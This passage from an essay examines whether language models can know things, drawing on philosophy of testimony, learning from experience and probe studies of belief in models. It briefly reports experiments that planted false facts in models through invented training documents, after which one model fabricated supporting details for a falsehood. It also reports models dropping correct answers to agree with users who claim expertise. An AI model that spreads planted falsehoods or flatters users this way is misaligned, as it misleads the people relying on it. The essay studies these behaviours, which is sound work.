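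More recordings of random players would only reinforce the model's estimate of two thirds. Retraining the model on its own wins corrects the mistake, because the results of its own games reflect how well it does after a diamond. Douglas and colleagues prove that in games with a limited number of moves, repeating this retraining leads to the best strategy, provided the model initially gives every move some chance. In their experiment with noughts and crosses, two rounds of retraining raised a network's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first.

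### Experience, physical models and scientific leaps

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that language models rely too much on other people's experience. They expect that learning from human data will not take systems far beyond what people already know. They propose agents that learn continually from long streams of their own actions and observations, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world rather than a rater's opinion of an answer. They say a system that had learned to reason from people of three centuries ago would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and would have needed contact with the world to find out where those terms fail.

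One of Silver and Sutton's examples, Google DeepMind's mathematical system AlphaProof, also illustrates the usual reply to them. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. It progressed by acting and checking, but it built on human proofs. Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that recorded experience can supply the method as well as the facts. Developers already use reinforcement learning on top of pretraining, so much of the disagreement with Silver and Sutton is about how far reinforcement learning can go and how much pretraining it needs.

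Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li put more weight on the physical world. LeCun argues that animals and small children learn how objects behave without language, and that predicting words is a poor way to learn this. He proposes systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the next state of the world in abstract form, without every detail. Li argues that intelligence requires understanding space and how things move and interact, and her company builds models that generate three-dimensional scenes.

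Both proposals call for models that predict what will happen after an action, so a camera alone would not meet either. That requirement is right, given the difference between seeing and doing, but it means the case for physical models can't rest on the amount of information in video. A video of a needle falling before rain leaves the same doubt as the log. Videos do show people knocking over glasses and striking matches, but text describes such actions too. Data that record a machine's own actions and what followed have the clearest advantage. Language leaves out much of what these data contain, such as how hard to grip a wet glass.

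Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models are good at generalising from data and increasingly good at deduction, but that great scientific advances need a leap to new principles that neither ability provides. His main example is Einstein's route to general relativity, which began when Einstein imagined a person in free fall who feels no weight. Zahavy thinks language is not enough to make such a leap, and that a system would need something like a simulation of physical experience.

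One reply is that people have described thought experiments in words since Galileo, so a model can learn how they work by reading. But following Einstein's argument in print is much easier than coming up with it. Another is that systems working in language have proved theorems mathematicians had not managed to prove, and some of those proofs needed new ideas. This is good evidence that such systems do more than rearrange what they have read. It is weaker evidence about physics, because checking a proof doesn't require finding out anything about the world.

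Experiments with agents bear more directly on the dispute. By late 2026, GPT-6 Astra could work out the direct causes in a system whose variables had meaningless names, and could often repair a greenhouse whose controls worked differently from how books describe them. It had to find those answers by acting. But the designers had listed every control in advance, and the cause was always either on the list or detectable with a listed measurement. Einstein had no such list, and none of these benchmarks requires a model to think of a kind of cause that nobody has described.

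## Whether what the model has is knowledge

The clerk in the lighthouse example knows that it rained without having seen the rain, and people know most things this way. Nearly everyone knows their date of birth, for example, though nobody remembers being born. No one has the time or means to master every subject, as Marchal, Chan and colleagues point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), so everyone depends on what scientists, journalists and other people report. The fact that a text-only model hasn't observed the world therefore doesn't show by itself that the model knows nothing. A critic has to find another fault, either in how the model got its information or in what it does with it.

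### Knowing because someone said so

Philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker. David Hume thought that trust must rest on experience of how reliable people are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls views like Hume's reductionism, because they reduce learning from testimony to perception, memory and inference. On this view, the clerk sees the entry, remembers that the keeper has usually been right, and infers that it rained.

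Reductionists about testimony hold that a hearer needs reasons for trust that do not themselves come from testimony. Such reasons are hard to get. To check Alice's word, a person may have to ask Bill, and then ask Carly whether Bill is honest. Few adults have checked much of what they believe about history or medicine, and three-year-olds have checked almost nothing, yet they seem to learn from their parents. Some reductionists require only evidence about the particular speaker on this kind of occasion. But a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel has little evidence even of that kind, and still seems justified in believing the answer.

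Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume's, thought that people may believe what they hear unless they have a reason not to. He held that people naturally tend to tell the truth, to believe others and to sense when someone is untrustworthy. More recently, Tyler Burge has defended a similar default, arguing that an intelligible message normally comes from a rational source, and a rational source is normally a guide to truth. Critics usually object that this default permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines aliens dropping a notebook that appears to be in English and reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. A reader has no reason to doubt the report, but believing it would be irrational. Her compromise requires the hearer to have some reason for trust, though not a strong one, and the speaker to be actually reliable.

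Lackey also challenged the idea that speakers can pass on only what they know themselves. Stella, a creationist schoolteacher, does not believe that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, but she has read the textbooks and teaches her fourth-grade class that it did. Lackey argues that the children come to know this from Stella, although she does not know it herself. One reply is that only the first person in a chain of testimony has to know, and the biologists who wrote the textbooks presumably did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* records that Lackey and others have counterexamples to this version too.

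A language model could be in Stella's position. If Lackey is right, a user could learn from a model's answer that it rained, even if the model believes nothing. So the fact that people learn from models does not show whether the models know anything.

### Whether training on text is being told

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines testimony as a speaker's assertion of a declarative sentence to a hearer or audience. Much of a training corpus is something else, such as questions, novels and program code. Even when an author does assert something, the model is rarely part of the intended audience. This matters to philosophers who think that telling people something means giving them an assurance, and that the assurance is what justifies their belief. The keeper gave no assurance to a language model. But someone who overhears a conversation can learn from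 it without being given an assurance, so the lack of one does not settle whether a model can learn from text.

A hearer also normally understands a language before learning facts from it. A model starts pretraining with random weights and has to learn English from the same pages that are supposed to inform it. Children also learn a language while learning from what people say, but they can often see what the adults are talking about. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady used a related point to defend trust in testimony. He argued that if people's reports had no regular connection with the facts, nobody could work out what the reports meant, so anyone who understands a language has some reason to think that its speakers often tell the truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists this among the arguments that don't depend on experience. It is less help to a text-only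 model, because the model can compare the reports only with other text.

A bigger difference is that pretraining rewards the model for predicting falsehoods. It changes the weights in the same way whether the keeper wrote "rain" on a wet day or a dry one. This resembles another of Lackey's examples, in which Quinn is so infatuated with Kevin that he believes whatever Kevin says. When Kevin truthfully says that he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes him. Lackey argues that Quinn does not know that Kevin is moving, because he would have believed it despite any amount of contrary evidence.

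However, a model can learn to predict a page without believing it. Training on pages by people who think the earth is flat makes a model better at predicting what such people write, but the model can still answer that the earth is round. It is less like Quinn than like a historian reading an archive of letters, none of them addressed to historians and some of them dishonest. The historian learns what people wrote, then works out what probably happened from who wrote each letter and what the other letters contain. If pretraining gives a model knowledge of the world, it probably does so in this indirect way.

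A text-only model would have great difficulty meeting Hume's standard, since it can check documents only against other documents. A model that can run programs does better with software, because it can compare a manual with what the software does. This gives it a reason other than testimony to trust the manual.

"Being told" better describes what happens when a user pastes the log into a prompt. The model has already learned the language, the user presents the log as a record, and the model can check the log against whatever else it has learned.

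### Whether a model believes anything

Knowledge is traditionally defined as justified true belief. Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, doubts that models have beliefs, because believing involves committing oneself to a claim despite uncertainty. Broersen still attributes knowledge to models in a pragmatic sense, similar to the sense in which texts contain knowledge. But a book of tide tables contains knowledge in this sense, and no one thinks the book knows when high tide is. Broersen's standard for belief may also be too strict, since most people believe that Paris is in France without ever having committed themselves to the claim in this way.

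A common argument against belief in models is that all they do is predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses the goal of a system with the means it uses. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, not for having true beliefs, but having true beliefs about some things helped them do so. Similarly, a model might keep track of what is true because this helps it predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for an internal state that would count as belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

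- **Accuracy.** The state is mostly right on questions where the model ought to be right.
- **Coherence.** The state fits together across rewordings, negations and combinations of sentences.
- **Uniformity.** Researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use.** The model relies on it, as a belief, in deciding what to write.

Accuracy alone is weak evidence that a state inside the model marks what is true. Researchers have to test accuracy on settled facts, where such a state is hard to distinguish from one that marks what most Westerners believe. Testing for coherence can rule out some states that only seem to mark truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein retested a probe that separated true sentences from false ones more than 80% of the time. When they added sentences containing "not", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

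Later work suggests that part of this problem comes from which layers researchers probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained only on plain statements classified such statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. In layers 4 to 10, however, they misclassified almost all negated statements. In the middle layers, they classified both kinds well. An early probe may be detecting only the association between "Paris" and "France", which is present in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

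*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on uniformity from probes trained on a model with 70 billion parameters, using five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and fiction. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But if a direction in the model's activity treats the fictional "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" and the factual "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level" alike, it can't be marking only what is true of the real world. It may be marking what the relevant texts support.

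The same probes did little better than chance when the model gave up its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Ying and colleagues still found directions that worked in every case by training on all the cases together. But pushing the model's activity along such a general direction made its answers slightly worse. Pushing along directions specific to one subject made it more confident in correct answers, so only the specific directions showed signs that the model uses them.

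Use is the hardest standard to test, because researchers often don't know what a model would do with a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain over a newspaper or an apple. Researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the representation as a belief. A model can also have the right information and not use it. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a small model asked to judge statements against premises answered "yes" in all 1,200 trials, although the correct answer was "no" in half of them. A probe could still identify the correct statements from the model's activity, even when the true and false versions contained the same words in a different order.

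People's beliefs also tend to survive new information that doesn't count against them. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured this in 12 models. Suppose that a model gives strong support to "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile than its belief about Paris, even if it gives both the same probability. Dies and colleagues define the stability of a belief P as

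$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of claims } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of claims } x}$$

where x ranges over the other claims in the test that the model doesn't reject, and t is the lowest probability at which the model counts as believing something. They estimated the probabilities with probes. The typical model scored 0.88 for where cities are, 0.74 for what words mean and 0.71 for what medicines treat.

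They then challenged the models' answers repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones shifted more in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, so the measure predicts something about behaviour. But "belief" has a weak meaning here. The probe sorts claims into true, false and neither, and counts a claim as believed if "true" is the most likely of the three, which can happen with a probability just above a third.

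### Telling belief from fact

Some evidence suggests that models do not understand what belief is. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises a study by James Zou and colleagues, who put 13,000 questions to 24 models. If a user says "I believe that" followed by a claim, then asks whether they believe it, the right answer is yes, even if the claim is false. Newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and tended to correct the user instead. *Belief in the Machine* (2024), by Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, reports that on an earlier version of the tests, models also lacked a firm grasp of the principle that only truths can be known.

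Models did much better with other people's beliefs. When asked what Mary believes, newer models were only 1.6% less accurate if the belief was false. This suggests that they can separate belief from fact but misread the question when it is about the user. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) reports further evidence from ten models with downloadable weights. Models were 50 percentage points more accurate on true claims than on false ones after "I vaguely remember", but 14 points less accurate on true claims after "I seriously doubt". With verbs such as "believe" and "think", telling the models not to check the facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, a larger improvement than one instruction would produce in a model that didn't understand belief.

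Having beliefs does not require understanding what beliefs are. Toddlers can believe there are biscuits in the cupboard before they can think about beliefs. These experiments matter more if knowledge requires reflection on one's own beliefs, as Sellars thought.

The evidence supports saying that some models have belief-like states about settled, familiar facts, but not that a model believes everything it writes.

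### Right answers and lucky ones

A belief must be true to be knowledge, and many philosophers add that it must be formed reliably. Marchal and colleagues find a reliabilist view useful for AI, on which a system need not understand truth as long as it reliably tracks it. They acknowledge that other philosophers deny that AI systems have justified beliefs as people do.

In Zou and colleagues' study, newer models correctly judged 91.1% of true statements and 91.5% of false ones. Those rates fall short of knowledge by Dretske's standard, since he denied that even a 94% chance of being right is enough. Whether a model knows a given fact also depends on how reliable it is about facts of that kind, rather than on its overall average. A model may be almost perfect on capital cities and poor on minor local history.

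A user may be unable to tell a model's doubtful answers from its reliable ones. *The Polite Liar* gives the example of a model that is 70% confident about each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right. Its confidence is accurate, but if it states every answer flatly, the user can't tell from the wording that some are doubtful. This is a serious fault in a source, but it doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge, since people can also state what they know and what they are guessing in the same tone.

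Even a usually reliable method can give a right answer by luck. Suppose a model has retained nothing of the keeper's log but has learned that noon is usually wet on that coast in March. Asked about 4 March, the model answers that it rained. The answer is true, but the model would have given the same answer if the day had been dry. Many philosophers would deny that this is knowledge, because the answer does not depend on whether it rained.

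Broersen argues that models' statements generally depend on the facts, so if the world had been different, the statements would have been different too. This is plausible for whatever many people have observed and recorded. If France had moved its capital to Lyon a century ago, Lyon would appear as the capital in the training text and in models' statements. But the argument works only where the text depends on the facts.

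Researchers can deliberately break the connection between text and the world. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), small models trained on invented documents that asserted a false fact went on to reason from it in causal questions and numerical estimates. Another version learned to treat any specially tagged statement in its prompt in a similar way. It brought one such falsehood into an unrelated debugging task, made up supporting details and dismissed the true account as outdated. These models seem to have used the false claims as beliefs, which supports the view that models can have beliefs. The experiment also shows that their beliefs follow the text rather than the world. The same would be true of the beliefs of someone who grew up reading only forged newspapers. That person would be ignorant because the newspapers were false, which wouldn't make readers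 of accurate newspapers any less knowledgeable.

### Earlier knowledge as evidence

Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, make a positive case for knowledge in models, using the account of evidence in Alexander Bird's *Knowing Science* (2023). Bird argues that evidence does not have to come from the senses. Tycho Brahe observed the planets, Kepler inferred from the observations that they move in ellipses, and Newton used Kepler's conclusion as evidence for his law of force without having to repeat Brahe's observations. People can also forget their original evidence for something and still know it. Bird remembers that lead melts at 327.5 °C, but not how he found this out. He thinks a reliable automatic process could take over every role that the senses now have in science.

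If earlier knowledge is as good as experience, a model could reason from what people have already found out. Gomes and Shyam count a model as believing something if it answers consistently when questioned repeatedly, for example by always denying that Hillary Clinton won the 2016 election. They argue that training causally connects the facts to the model's states in a reliable way. They also ask how the octopus's access to life on land differs from people's access to viruses or quarks. One difference is that physicists have instruments that respond to quarks, whereas the octopus has only messages. But a student who has only read about quarks also relies on messages, and surely knows something about quarks.

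This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that knowledge requires contact with the thing known, but it doesn't yet show that a model knows anything. Newton could use Kepler's conclusion as evidence because he knew it, and a model could use the contents of an astronomy book as evidence only if it first came to know them. Bird's account explains how knowledge grows from earlier knowledge, but a model has no earlier knowledge to start from.

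Gomes and Shyam also argue that because people have used information from AI systems to gain further knowledge about board games and protein folding, that information must itself have been knowledge. But it may have been known only by the people who used it, and not by the systems. A navigator can use a tide table as evidence when planning a voyage, even though the table doesn't know anything.

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) credit models with a more limited kind of knowledge, which they call "instrumental knowledge". A model has it if it does well enough at a wide range of tasks. Pretraining can teach a model to recognise a task from the text, for example that a summary comes after "TL;DR". "Worldly knowledge" also involves using a world model that captures how things affect each other. A translation program could have a lot of instrumental knowledge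 but little worldly knowledge.

Their example is whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. GPT-4 correctly chose the ball on the box ten times out of ten. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. People who picture the objects would not be misled by the change of words, so GPT-4 was probably comparing phrases rather than forces. Its answers were also incoherent in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense. However, the example is weak evidence about current models, and Yildirim and Paul accepted from the start that worldly knowledge comes in degrees. The taxi network's internal street map meets the requirement for a world model in its small domain.

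The distinction helps describe what a model can do, but it is doubtful as a test of what the model knows. A child who has memorised that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia may have no idea where Mongolia is or what a capital does. The child has very little of a world model, yet most people would say that the child knows the capital. Worldly knowledge seems closer to understanding, which takes more than knowing a single fact.

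### Seven differences from human judgment

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Matjaž Perc argue that what a model has is not knowledge. They divide judgment into seven stages and claim that people and models differ fundamentally at each.

| Stage | People | Language models, on their account |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Begin with the senses and social contact | Begin with text |
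| Parsing | Pick out objects, people and intentions | Split text into tokens |
| Experience | Use memories, intuitive physics and learned concepts | Use statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason with causal models | Rely on correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can suspend judgment | Must always produce an output |
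| Value | Have something at stake | Estimate probabilities, with nothing at stake |

The term "Epistemia" describes a condition in which an answer's plausibility replaces any evaluation of whether it is true. Users feel that they know something although no one has judged it. On this account, Epistemia persists even when the answers are accurate.

Several of the differences have little to do with knowledge. The clerk has no sensory contact with the rain and may not care whether it rained, but still knows that it did. Celi's *Understanding Is Not in the Text* (2026), replying to a related argument by Quattrociocchi, similarly points out that much human knowledge is second-hand and depends on language, inference and other people's checks. Celi agrees that models lack access to the world, and thinks they are distinctive because they produce meaningful language without any commitment to reality.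 Celi holds that understanding lies in taking responsibility for what one means. That may be a good requirement for a witness or a doctor, but it seems too strong for knowledge in general, since the toddler can know where the biscuits are without taking any such responsibility.

This comparison also ends the parsing stage too early. After the text is split into tokens, later layers take each token's context into account.

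The claims about causality and uncertainty are more relevant, but they are too absolute. GPT-6 Astra's success with controlled experiments is hard to explain if models can rely only on correlations. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that nothing inside a model separates true continuations from false ones. The probes described above did separate them, even if the models used the difference inconsistently.

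A model can also suspend judgment. It must produce some output, but the output can be "I don't know", and developers can have a system answer only when its estimated confidence is above a threshold. Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard such replies as mere wording, with no internal signal of confidence behind them. Researchers can test whether there is such a signal, and the results vary between models. Training can encourage models to say "I don't know". According to *The Polite Liar*, rewarding this reply made models more truthful on questions that invite common mistakes, though people found them less helpful.

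Two differences remain between models and people. They differ in degree in how well they judge their own uncertainty, and they differ in what corrects them. A person who misjudges the sky gets wet and can learn from it, but a model with fixed weights that makes the same mistake won't change unless someone retrains it.

The complaint about users does not settle the matter either. A patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis also gets an answer without judging it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would say that the doctor has judged the diagnosis, whereas a model has no beliefs to examine or revise. But the evidence from inside models makes it doubtful that they lack beliefs.

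### A gale, a shipwreck and a ruined lighthouse

Suppose that a gale struck the coast near the lighthouse many years ago, and a thousand people wrote about it independently. A newspaper then made up a story that the gale had sunk a ship called the *Marigold*, and thousands of people repeated it. After a model's training data ended, a second gale brought the lighthouse down. Someone asks the model about the first gale, the sinking of the *Marigold* and the fall of the lighthouse, and gives it no other information.

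| Question | Model's answer | Is it true? | Would the answer have been different if the facts had been? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a gale strike the coast? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did it sink the *Marigold*? | Yes | No | No |
| Is the lighthouse still standing? | Yes | No | No |

The first answer has the best claim to be knowledge. The model has probably retained the fact because it was trained on so many separate descriptions, and it should give the same answer however the user words the question. The thousand reports would not exist if there had been no gale. Some of the witnesses may have been careless or dishonest, but it is very unlikely that they all made up the same gale independently. A sceptic can still deny that the model believes its answer, but can't reasonably object that the model's information is second-hand, because everyone alive today also learned of the gale from reports.

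The second answer is not knowledge, because it is false, but making it true would not be enough. Suppose the *Marigold* did sink that night, although the newspaper knew nothing about it and invented the report. The model's answer would then be true, and just as consistent as before, but it would have been the same if the ship had reached harbour. People who believed the newspaper are in the same position. Rebus Community's *Social Epistemology* describes a principle that would normally support them: evidence that someone has evidence for a claim is itself evidence for the claim. Thousands of repetitions make it look as though many people had evidence about the *Marigold*, when nobody did.

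An experiment on notes shared between AI agents shows how repetition can mislead a model. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), models had to answer from the notes alone. When the notes contained one false claim and nothing to contradict it, the models repeated it 97% to 99% of the time, which is unsurprising since they had no other source. When the notes also contained a true claim, the models gave the false answer alone 15% of the time, rising to 42% with three or more false entries. The notes were in the models' context, so the figures don't carry over to training, but repeated falsehoods are a danger there too.

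The third answer was true when training ended but is now false. Even if the lighthouse had survived, the model would not have known that it was still standing in the week of the second gale, because nothing that happened that week could have affected the answer. The model can still know some things about the period after training. If it has learned how the tides work on that coast, it can calculate when high tide was on the day the lighthouse fell, as a person with a tide table could.

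A search or a pasted news report would give the model testimony about the collapse. In the experiments with tagged false facts, the models were less likely to treat events after their training data ended as part of their own knowledge and tended to attribute them to the prompt, which is a sensible way to treat news from a single source. Without such a report, the model is like a sailor who has been out of contact for months and assumes that the lighthouse is still there. Unlike the sailor, who knows roughly how long the voyage has lasted, the model cannot tell how out of date it is unless something in the prompt gives the date.
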